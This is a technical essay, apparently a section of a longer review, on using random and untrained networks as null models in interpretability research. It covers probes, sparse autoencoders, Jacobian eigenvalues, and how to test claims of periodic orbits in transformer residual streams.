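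Researchers have found that several popular kinds of interpretability result also appear in random networks. This often changes what the result means, though it doesn't always make the result false.

### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests.

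*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon experiment with BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. The model's weights were random, so it had learned nothing about English or films. It was given 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For every layer, the study averaged the token vectors of each sentence, computed the principal components of these averages and correlated each component with the labels. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted the sentiment with some success.

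The correlations are less interesting because, according to the study, a standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove them. The probe's success may well be genuine. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a sentence's average vector depends on which words it contains, and a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The activations therefore carry information about sentiment from the text, even though the network computes nothing about sentiment.

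The study distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail. One is estimation error, which includes results that change with the random seed or come from running too many tests. Another is misspecification, when even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, such as a fitted rotation that explains only a fifth of the variation. A third is measuring something other than what the finding claims. The probe has this problem, and so does the 2025 rotation result, which reported a count of direction changes as orbits.

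The remaining failure is non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off B changes nothing, which fits the explanation that only A matters. Switching off A also changes nothing, which fits the explanation that only B matters. More data of this kind cannot decide between them. But we can intervene by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which could not happen if only B mattered. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation that only A matters. A comparison with random networks would not have ruled out either explanation, which is why the study calls the correction of dead-salmon results a low bar.

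### A hundred random networks

The proposed test uses the Monte Carlo p-value described earlier, with random networks in place of surrogate series. The study used 100 random networks, so p could not fall below about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the trained model's lead grew in later layers. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that BERT computes nothing about sentiment, because a probe with hundreds of inputs and only about 900 training sentences is noisy and could easily miss a modest advantage.

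For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the probes again beat a simple baseline, but only those trained on the middle layers beat probes trained on the random networks. According to the study, this does not show that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

In the last case, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that Pythia-160m, a small language model, produces for their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which random blocks reduced to about 0.38 by the last layer. Trained blocks did slightly better than random ones. The final trained layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random average, mainly because the random networks differed so little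 from one another. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed the geographic information to the layers, although it was mostly in the embeddings.

### Readable features in random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to one concept. Since an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, they usually use a language model to check them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes an explanation of the feature, and uses it to predict where the feature is active in other passages. Accurate predictions give the feature a high interpretability score.

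In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions in which they had replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores were near chance in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the scoring method does not rate all features highly.

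Features in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. A feature active only on the word "Tuesday" is very easy to explain, so it gets a high score even though the network does almost nothing to produce it.

One reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues conclude something similar, that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found something learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

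Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Some SAEs had their feature directions fixed at random values, and others had the weights that determine when each feature is active fixed at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. However, one baseline was not fully random, because its directions could move up to 37 degrees from where they started (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which leaves plenty of room for learning.

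A test on artificial data gives stronger evidence because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and tested whether four types of SAE could recover them. Three types found only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore fit activations closely without finding most of the features that produced them.

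### When every smooth field passes

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, faced a problem very similar to the one with layers. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to output the solution of a differential equation at a position x and time t. They trained SAEs on the hidden activations at 20,000 points in space and time, and correlated each feature with physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave. They computed these quantities from independent solutions, so the network's output could not create the match.

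A common test is to shuffle a quantity's values across the grid and see whether the correlation disappears. Patil and colleagues found that every quantity passed, with a correlation more than five standard deviations above the shuffled average (Z > 5). They reject the test because shuffling destroys smoothness. Two smooth fields often correlate by accident, for instance when both rise from left to right, while shuffled values hardly correlate with anything. On the 4,000 points they kept for evaluation, a feature's typical correlation with shuffled values would be about 1/√4000, or 0.016, so a correlation of only 0.08 would give a Z of 5.

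They used other networks as the null instead. For each of their six main equations, they ran the whole analysis on 5 untrained networks and on 15 networks trained on the other five equations. A result counted only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the results from these 20 networks. Of 25 quantities, 13 passed with the best single feature and 16 with a linear probe. In the network for Burgers' equation, which describes a forming shock, the probe recovered the shock's steepness with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.43 for the null.

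The strongest evidence comes from the terms of the equations. A network that solves Burgers' equation has to balance the diffusion term against the others, but there is no such pressure on an untrained network to represent that term. Patil and colleagues fixed five predictions about such terms before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. In one case the R² for the diffusion term was 0.99, against 0.15 for the null networks. They also correctly predicted that the size of the solution itself would not beat the null by the required margin.

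The threshold is only approximate because the 15 differently trained networks, three for each of five equations, are not independent draws. Mixing them with untrained networks also makes it less clear which alternative a result has ruled out.

Two of Patil and colleagues' networks show how comparison with the null can mislead in either direction. The network for the heat equation had an error of only 0.1%, but none of its features beat the null because the equation's solution is so smooth that any network can represent it. Features from the network for a fast-moving wave beat the null on all four quantities, even though that network had an error of 98% and failed to solve its equation. One feature seemed to follow x − 30t, the coordinate that moves with the wave. Since x only runs from −1 to 1, this coordinate almost entirely measures time, and the correlation was only −0.04 once they removed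 the effect of t. Depth could create a similar spurious correlation in a transformer, where many quantities grow from layer to layer.

### What training did to the layers' derivatives

Fernando and Guitchounts compared their 2025 rotation count with shuffled layers. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (May 2026), they used an untrained network as the null. They computed the Jacobian, the matrix of a layer's derivatives, for every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. OLMo's developers released weights from several stages of training, including step 0, before any learning. Any structure in its Jacobians at step 0 comes from the architecture and the initial weights.

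The table gives some of the results for OLMo.

| Measurement | Step 0 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of all layers combined | 326 | 42 |
| Self-alignment in early, middle and late layers | 0.64, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.43, 0.65, 0.86 |
| Layers that amplify units linking several communities | 0 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Alignment between neighbouring layers (chance is 0.016) | 0.016 | 0.032 |

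The effective rank estimates how many independent directions of change at the first layer can still have an effect after the last layer. Training creates a bottleneck in OLMo, reducing the effective rank from 326 to 42. In Llama, only about 7 of 4,096 directions remain. OLMo's reduction is about eightfold, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. The true reduction could be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512 directions and may have underestimated the untrained value.

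Communities are groups of units whose activations rise and fall together. Trained OLMo tends to amplify changes in units that link several communities, and step 0 does not, so this too is learned. (Gemma mostly does the opposite, dampening such changes in its early and middle layers.) At every layer, the communities also explained more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes did, but this effect did not come from training, since it was already present at step 0 and was largest there. With random groups as the only null, one could easily have credited it to training.

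Self-alignment measures how much the 64 directions that a layer responds to most strongly overlap with the 64 in which its output changes most. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for random directions. The high values in late layers come mostly from the architecture, while the lower values in early and middle layers emerged during training. Fernando and Guitchounts describe layers with low values as near-pure rotators, but a layer can have low self-alignment without making activations cycle. For example, a matrix that turns (a, b) into (0, 5a) responds to one direction and produces output in another, but applying it twice gives zero.

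The step-0 comparison also does not rule out a simpler explanation for the change in self-alignment. Each block adds to the stream, so J equals I + R, where I is the identity matrix and R is the layer's own contribution. If R is small, J is nearly the identity and therefore nearly symmetric, whatever R looks like. Training could reduce self-alignment just by making R larger, even if R were pure noise. Random networks whose weights are as large as the trained ones, like those of Heap and colleagues, could distinguish the two explanations.

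Fernando and Guitchounts ran a similar check on the bottleneck. They split each Jacobian into a part that holds its eigenvalues and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with random numbers of the same overall size. In Llama, this raised the effective rank from 7 to 216. The bottleneck therefore depends on how the remainder is arranged, not just on its size.

### How many complex eigenvalues to expect

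The study reports that about 98% of the Jacobians' eigenvalues come in complex pairs, in every model and layer. As in the looped models, such pairs mean that small deviations rotate. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotational modes at every depth. The 98% figure alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, because most eigenvalues of a large random real matrix also come in complex pairs.

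A two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has complex eigenvalues when (a − d)² + 4bc is negative. This never happens in a symmetric matrix, because b equals c. It is quite common in non-symmetric matrices, and all-real eigenvalues become very rare as those matrices grow. According to *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016), an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has only real eigenvalues with probability 2^(−n(n−1)/4), which is 71% for n = 2 and about one in six million for n = 10.

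Edelman, Kostlan and Shub worked out the expected number of real eigenvalues. For large n it is approximately

√(2n/π),

as *How many zeros of a random polynomial are real?* also reports. With n = 4,096, the width of Llama and OLMo, this gives 51 real eigenvalues, so 98.8% are complex. The matrix need not be Gaussian, since *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same limit for matrices filled with random plus and minus ones. Nor does the identity in J = I + R matter here. It adds 1 to every eigenvalue, and a complex number plus 1 is still complex.

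A layer multiplies by several weight matrices in succession, so a product of random matrices may be a closer comparison than a single one. *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (2017) shows that a product of m Gaussian matrices of size n × n has about √(2nm/π) real eigenvalues.

| Matrix | Real eigenvalues expected | Share complex |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, n = 4,096 (Llama, OLMo) | 51 | 98.8% |
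| Gaussian, n = 2,560 (Gemma) | 40 | 98.4% |
| Product of two Gaussians, n = 4,096 | 72 | 98.2% |
| Any symmetric matrix | all | 0% |

The reported 98% is therefore about what random matrices would give. If anything, it is slightly low, since 2% of 4,096 is 82 real eigenvalues, and the number in a Gaussian matrix typically varies by only five or six. The figure shows that the Jacobians are not symmetric, but it is no evidence that training created the rotation.

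The study reports that at step 0 the eigenvalues cluster tightly around 1 at every layer after the first, with imaginary parts near zero. It does not give the share of complex eigenvalues at step 0 separately. That share could well be close to 98% too, because the study counts an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeds one millionth. An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.001i would count, although it rotates a deviation so little that a full circle would take more than 6,000 layers.

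The angle of rotation would be a better statistic than the share of complex eigenvalues. Training spreads the cluster into a wide cloud, which suggests the amount of rotation per layer is at least partly learned.

The benchmark is only a rough guide. Trained weights are not independent random numbers, and the weight matrices in an MLP block are not square. The eigenvalues come from a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 texts, and each text's Jacobian leaves out the influence of the other tokens on the last one. The 98% figure is also rounded and covers three models of two different widths.

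Even strong rotation at every layer would not necessarily produce a loop. Successive layers would also have to turn the stream in roughly the same plane, but the leading directions of neighbouring layers align little better than chance.

### Choosing a null

As with surrogate series, what a rejection shows depends on what the null model keeps.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a rejection shows |
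|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The activations carry some information about the labels |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | Training changed the result, perhaps only through the size of the weights |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Also what the embeddings have learned | The trained blocks add something to the embeddings |
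| Early checkpoint | The architecture and all training up to that point | Later training changed the result |
| Random orthogonal transformation | All distances and angles between states | The finding depends on the particular units |
| Networks trained on other tasks | The architecture and the general effects of training | The finding is specific to the task |

Shuffled labels are the weakest of these null models for most purposes, because a randomly initialised BERT can pass the test. The test is even weaker when the labels vary smoothly, as seen in the physics networks.

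The choice between random weights and an early checkpoint as the null model can affect the result. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights matched in size to the trained weights resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 networks did. A finding that is absent at step 0 might therefore still appear in a random network with larger weights.

A random orthogonal transformation rotates the whole residual stream, so that each new unit is a mixture of all the old ones. It is a sensible null for claims about single units. If randomly mixed units make as many turns as the originals, the original units have no special role in the turning. But this null cannot test whether the stream returns to an earlier state, because the transformation preserves distances exactly. Every surrogate therefore gives the same result as the real data, and the p-value is 1. Nor can it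 test the results of an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the transformation.

### When a random network is too strict

A random network is a strict null because it keeps the real architecture and receives the real text, both of which can produce genuine structure. The heat-equation network failed the test even though it represented its solution almost perfectly. Later layers can still use part-of-speech information that comes from the embeddings. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that SAEs may accurately describe the simple things a random network does, such as keeping different words distinct.

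The objection is right if the question is whether a structure exists. It is weaker against claims that a model has learned something, which most interpretability papers make. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore suggests reporting how much the trained model adds beyond the random one, which seems better than reporting only a pass or fail.

Whether a system has a periodic orbit is a separate question from whether it has learned anything. The Hénon map involves no training and has infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. If an untrained looped model had a cycle of sixteen states, the cycle would meet the textbook definition of a periodic orbit, and its multipliers would determine whether it was unstable. Finding similar cycles in a hundred other random networks would not make it any less real. Conversely, a trained transformer could make far more turns than an untrained one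 without having an orbit, for instance because training had made successive layers cancel each other's changes more often.

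## Applying the orbit tests to a transformer's layers

Comparison with untrained networks can show that the path of a model's activations turns an unusual amount, but a periodic orbit must also return to an earlier state. As of late 2026, nobody has published a test of whether the residual stream of an ordinary language model does this as it passes through the layers. Farid, whose review found no such test, suggests looking for returns in looped models first, by plotting hidden states against later ones over many repeats of the loop.

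Several groups have run parts of the missing test for other purposes, and the design below combines those parts. Its worked examples are simple calculations that do not come from any of the papers.

### Returning when the vector keeps growing

The test should compare whole vectors of 4,096 numbers instead of plotting one unit against its own gradient. Attention brings in information from other token positions. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) treats this information as an outside input to the layer's map. A strict test would therefore compare the vectors at all positions.

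The vector also gets longer with depth. If a sublayer adds u to the stream h, the squared length becomes

|h + u|² = |h|² + 2h·u + |u|².

If an update u is at right angles to the stream h, h·u is zero and the stream still gets longer. The stream gets shorter only if the update points against it strongly enough to outweigh the update's own length. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average length in Llama 3.2 1B rises about a hundredfold, from 9.26 to 941.86, and that other models show the same trend. With that much growth, a late vector cannot equal a much shorter early one.

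A reasonable remedy is to divide every vector by its length, because Llama's blocks rescale the stream before using it and so respond mainly to its direction. Length still matters, since the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. The stream can therefore return to an earlier direction without returning to an earlier state.

Rescaling also makes late states look alike. In a random walk in many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the positions after l and m steps is about √(l/m), where l is the smaller number. The positions after 5 and 11 steps are 48 degrees apart, while those after 58 and 64 steps are 18 degrees apart. A search for close returns with a fixed threshold of 20 degrees would count the second pair as a return, although the walk never turns back.

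It is safer to ask whether the distance rises and then falls. Let D(k) be the typical distance between states k sublayers apart. For a suspected loop of six sublayers, we can use the return ratio

Q = D(6)/D(3).

If the stream follows a closed loop of six sublayers, it is on the far side after three and back at the start after six, so Q is zero. In a random walk with perpendicular steps of equal length, the squared distance is proportional to the number of steps, so Q is √2 (about 1.41), or slightly less after rescaling. A full test would also scan other periods and repeat the scan on every surrogate.

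Outliers can spoil this measure. *S2D* (2026) reviews evidence that Adam, the most common training algorithm, produces coordinates far larger than the rest. If one coordinate dominates, the distance between two vectors depends almost entirely on that coordinate. The analyst should repeat the test without the largest coordinates.

### Ten cycles are very few

Fernando and Guitchounts counted 10.74 turns in 64 snapshots, or about six sublayers per turn, so one pass through the model contains about ten cycles. With a multiplier of 1.5 per cycle, a deviation of 1% of the loop's size grows to about 58% after ten cycles, and the path has left the orbit. With a multiplier of 4, the deviation reaches 64% after three cycles.

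To follow an unstable orbit for most of the forward pass, the residual stream would have to start very close to it. A chaotic system eventually comes that close if it runs for long enough, but a forward pass starts at the token's embedding and ends after a fixed number of layers. If most prompts still traced the same loop for ten cycles, the loop would more likely be a stable orbit that attracts nearby paths.

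The snapshots are also widely spaced. The 62 changes of angle cover 10.74 turns, or 5.8 sublayers per turn, so six sublayers overshoot a full turn by about 14 degrees. Even on a perfect circle, the state would miss its starting point by 12% of the diameter, so a close-return search needs a threshold at least that large.

A recurrence plot of 64 snapshots contains 2,016 distinct pairs. An orbit with a period of six sublayers that lasted ten cycles would produce long diagonal lines at offsets of 6, 12 and 18 sublayers, which would be easy to see. If it lasted only two cycles, it would produce one line of about six dots, and a smooth random series could produce a similar line. Periods above about 20 sublayers are too long to detect, because at most three cycles fit into the pass. *The effect of timescale separation on the tipping window* (2025) finds orbits of the Lorenz system in the recurrence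 matrix of a much longer trajectory, and its plot of that matrix shows only the first 4,000 steps.

The closest thing to a recurrence plot over depth comes from vision transformers, which process images. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) computed the cosine similarity between each token's states at every pair of layers. In all the models they show, the similar pairs form squares along the diagonal, so the state changes little within a group of consecutive layers and more between groups. A periodic orbit would instead produce stripes parallel to the diagonal. A cycle of six sublayers would take three layers, so the plot could show it. The squares are therefore some evidence against large loops in vision models, and it would be easy to make the same plot for Llama.

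Using 1,000 prompts is of limited help in finding periodic orbits. *Data Based Identification and Prediction of Nonlinear and Complex Dynamical Systems* (2017) cites several methods for finding them in short or transient recordings. Such methods can pool recordings if the same map produced them all. In a transformer, each prompt passes through layer 20 only once. The 1,000 prompts give a good picture of what that layer does, and of how fast neighbouring paths separate there, but they never show it acting twice in one pass, and they don't add to the number of cycles a pass can contain.

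### Surrogates made from the updates

One can preserve the way the residual stream accumulates by altering the 63 differences between successive snapshots and adding them up again. A fourth surrogate keeps the path the same and changes the axes.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in random order | The first and last states, and every update | The order of the updates |
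| Updates with random signs | The size and place of every update | Steady drift, and any tendency of updates to reinforce or cancel each other |
| Phase-randomised updates | The average correlation between updates a given number of steps apart | Any structure beyond those averages |
| Random orthogonal directions | The whole path and all distances | Any special role of the original units |

Reordering the updates freely would create a new problem, because updates differ systematically with depth. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), updates in Llama 3.1 70B become much smaller near the middle of the model, relative to the residual stream, and larger again in the last few layers. It is better to exchange updates only between neighbouring layers, and attention updates only with other attention updates.

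Sign flips should apply to the whole update vector, to preserve the relations between units. A difference from these surrogates may still reflect only drift. Fernando and Guitchounts observed that units tend to keep their sign through the layers. Steady updates in one direction could produce this pattern, and random flips remove that steadiness.

Phase randomisation needs updates of roughly constant size, and it must apply the same random phases to all units, again to preserve their relations. It also keeps any regular six-step rhythm. The average squared distance between states k steps apart depends only on the correlations that this method preserves, so Q will be nearly the same in the surrogates as in the data. These surrogates can therefore test whether individual returns are closer, or last longer, than an ordinary linear rhythm would produce, but not whether the stream rotates.

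Rotating the stream to random directions preserves every distance, so it can test the turning count but not Q. Two papers give good reason to expect randomly mixed units to turn about as often as the originals. *ARO* (2026) explains that the freedom to rotate the stream is exact in transformers with the kind of rescaling Llama uses. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. Their streams differed by what looked like a uniformly random rotation, so unit 100 in one copy has no counterpart in another.

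The outliers are a reason for doubt, because Adam adjusts each coordinate separately and can make the original axes special. They also complicate the control. A random direction gives each unit a weight of about 1/64, so a unit 200 times larger than the others would contribute about three times as much as all the rest combined. The projection onto nearly every random direction would then mostly track that one unit's activation.

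### Rhythms built into the architecture

Attention and MLP sublayers alternate, which builds a two-sublayer cycle into a transformer. Fernando and Guitchounts found that MLP blocks make larger changes than attention blocks, which is enough to make the activations of many units zigzag regularly. One can check for this effect by keeping only the activations recorded before each attention sublayer. This removes the two-sublayer cycle, but a loop of six sublayers remains as a loop of three layers.

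Gemma 2's architecture has a second period, of two layers or four sublayers, because its layers alternate between local attention, which covers only a window of recent tokens, and global attention, which covers the whole context. A cycle in the activations could come from this alternation, so the preliminary Gemma 2 results that Fernando and Guitchounts mention are an imperfect replication of the Llama result.

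Gemma 3 has five local layers for every global one, so its layer pattern repeats every twelve sublayers. If loops took four sublayers in Gemma 2 and twelve in Gemma 3, the architecture would be the obvious cause. Llama 3.1 uses the same design in every layer, so a six-sublayer loop there would need a different explanation.

### Prompts as replicates

Llama's 4,096 units are not independent observations. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined the weights that scale each unit at the input to each block. In 16 language models, about 99% of these weights followed a common trend across the layers. If Llama's units moved together in 41 groups of about 100, the standard error of their average would be about ten times larger than for independent units.

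Prompts make better replicates, each giving one value of Q, but they have to be distinct. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) uses 32 prompts per run in one analysis, but these are either 4 prompts repeated 8 times or 8 repeated 4 times. Since a forward pass is deterministic, the repeats add no information about other texts.

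Passages from the same article are not fully independent either. When Dhor and Chen compared two halves of their data, they kept each document entirely in one half, because a random split makes the halves agree too well. They also resampled whole sequences to compute their error bars. The same precautions would be appropriate for the Wikipedia passages in the Llama experiment.

All prompts pass through the layers in the same order, even if the prompts are independent. For each surrogate, an analyst should therefore draw one random reordering of the layers, apply it to every prompt and average the results. Drawing a new reordering for each of 1,000 prompts would make the surrogate averages up to 32 times less variable, so a small chance effect of the layer order would look highly significant. The result would also apply only to the model tested, so a general claim needs several separately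 trained models.

### Planting a known orbit

A negative result means little if the test could not have found an orbit. One can check whether it could by adding a loop of known size to recorded activations and running the whole analysis on the modified data.

Suppose the background is a random walk with perpendicular steps of length 1, and we add a circle of radius A that takes six steps per turn. After three steps the circle contributes its full diameter, 2A, and after six it contributes nothing. The squared distances are then 3 + 4A² and 6, so

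Q = √(6/(3 + 4A²)).

| Radius A | Share of each squared step due to the circle | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 1.34 |
| 0.87 | 43% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.39 |

With 4,096 dimensions, Q would vary so little by chance that the test could easily detect the circle of radius 0.3. But the stream would be further from its starting point after six steps than after three, so a significant result can show rotation even when the stream isn't returning. For the whole stream to start moving back towards its starting point, the loop has to account for almost half of the squared length of each update.

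The residual stream could still form a smaller loop within a few dimensions. The test should therefore also search for planes in which the stream returns to an earlier point, much as jPCA looks for planes of rotation in motor cortex activity, and repeat the search on the surrogate data.

A second control would use a simulated map with an unstable orbit whose multiplier is 1.5. Each run would start at one of various distances from the orbit and keep 64 steps, to measure how often the test detects the orbit. The same trial should include trajectories that the test could mistake for an unstable orbit, such as an outward spiral around a fixed point.

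Planting a loop in the running model is harder because later layers may undo it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) rotated the activations in a narrow subspace once, at an early layer. The measured angle rose to between 100.5 and 103.5 degrees, but in several models it was within about a degree of normal by the second-to-last layer. Maintaining a planted loop would probably require changing the activations again at every sublayer.

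### Instability is the easy part

Farid measured how deviations grow across layers. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, the logarithm of the largest growth factor averaged 0.58 per layer after training, so the most sensitive deviation grew about a thousandfold over the whole model. But the average was already 0.45 before training, which gives a factor of about 220, so a random network with no orbit would also pass this test for instability.

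These factors are for the most sensitive direction and are not corrected for the growth of the stream. By contrast, *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) injected random noise one tenth as long as the state, tracked its size through later layers, and found growth factors of only 1.011 and 1.060 for two ordinary Qwen models and 0.892 for the looped model Huginn.

For an orbit, one would first find a close return, then multiply the derivatives of the sublayers between the two states. The eigenvalues of the product serve as multipliers only if the two states nearly coincide. Otherwise the product maps deviations at one state to deviations at another, and there is no reason to expect the next cycle to resemble the last. A good check is to perturb the stream slightly along the most unstable direction and see whether the deviation grows by a similar factor in each of the following cycles.

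### One rule for several layers

Even a close return with steady growth would not solve the problem that each layer has its own map. Jacobs and colleagues found a possible way around this in vision transformers. They divided the layers into a few consecutive groups and trained one block per group to reproduce the original states layer by layer when applied repeatedly. Two blocks recovered 96% of the image-classification accuracy of DINOv2, a large vision model, and three recovered 98%.

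Other checks suggest the stretches are real. In a smaller model, stretches chosen by similarity usually gave better results than random ones. In DINOv2, swapping layers within a stretch preserved accuracy, but swapping them between stretches made the model collapse.

Within one stretch, the repeated block is an autonomous map, so one could solve for its periodic orbits with Newton's method and compute their genuine multipliers. As with any fitted map, such an orbit would be evidence about the original model only if the repeated block follows nearly the same path as that model. Jacobs and colleagues found that the states converge in direction and recover from small disturbances, as one would expect near a stable fixed point. They did not report periodic orbits.

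### Is the loose term still useful?

One could defend "unstable periodic orbit" as a description of how the plots look. The manual for TISEAN's orbit search states that it uses the term loosely, and Nishikawa and colleagues gave "basin" a working definition for transformers. Borrowing a term can also lead to experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried.

The defence works if the term predicts something that "rotation" does not. An unstable periodic orbit implies that the full state comes back, that nearby paths leave at a steady rate, and that small, well-timed pushes could keep the stream on the loop. The term is useful to someone who tests these predictions, but when a writer means none of them and is only describing rotation, readers may reasonably assume more. For example, Jacobs and colleagues cite the 2025 Llama paper among works that observed or exploited "contiguous block recurrence"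 in language models, although that paper did not test whether any layers share a rule. The orbit language may not have caused this reading, but it makes such a reading easier.

"Rotation" can also describe a change across layers without calling it an orbit, as in *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026). They studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B when prompts told it either to answer honestly or to lie. In each condition, they found the direction that separates true statements from false ones. The two directions were roughly parallel in earlier layers, then at right angles, and nearly opposite by the later layers, a change of about half a turn. Yang and colleagues measured this in all 4,096 dimensions and tried 156 versions of the instruction to lie.

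*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) also finds that a fixed rotation accounts for most of what any fixed linear map can explain about a layer's update, so rotation over a limited number of layers is quite plausible. The table shows what further results would add, assuming the test can find planted orbits.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reordered updates and random directions give the same turning count as the real units | The count is no evidence of special rotation in the units |
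| Q is no lower than in the surrogates, in the whole stream or in any plane searched | The test refutes the orbit claim for periods it can detect |
| Q is clearly lower than in the surrogates but stays above 1 | Finite-time rotation, without a return |
| The loop's period follows the pattern of layer types | The architecture probably causes the loop |
| Q is close to zero for most prompts, and nearby paths converge | A temporary loop that attracts, so "unstable" is wrong |
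| Q is close to zero, and nearby paths leave at a similar rate in each cycle | An unstable loop over a limited number of layers, which could be called an orbit if the author defines the term |
| One repeated block reproduces the layers, has a periodic orbit with a multiplier above 1, and the real stream follows that orbit for several cycles | "Unstable periodic orbit" is justified for the repeated block, and as an approximation for the model |
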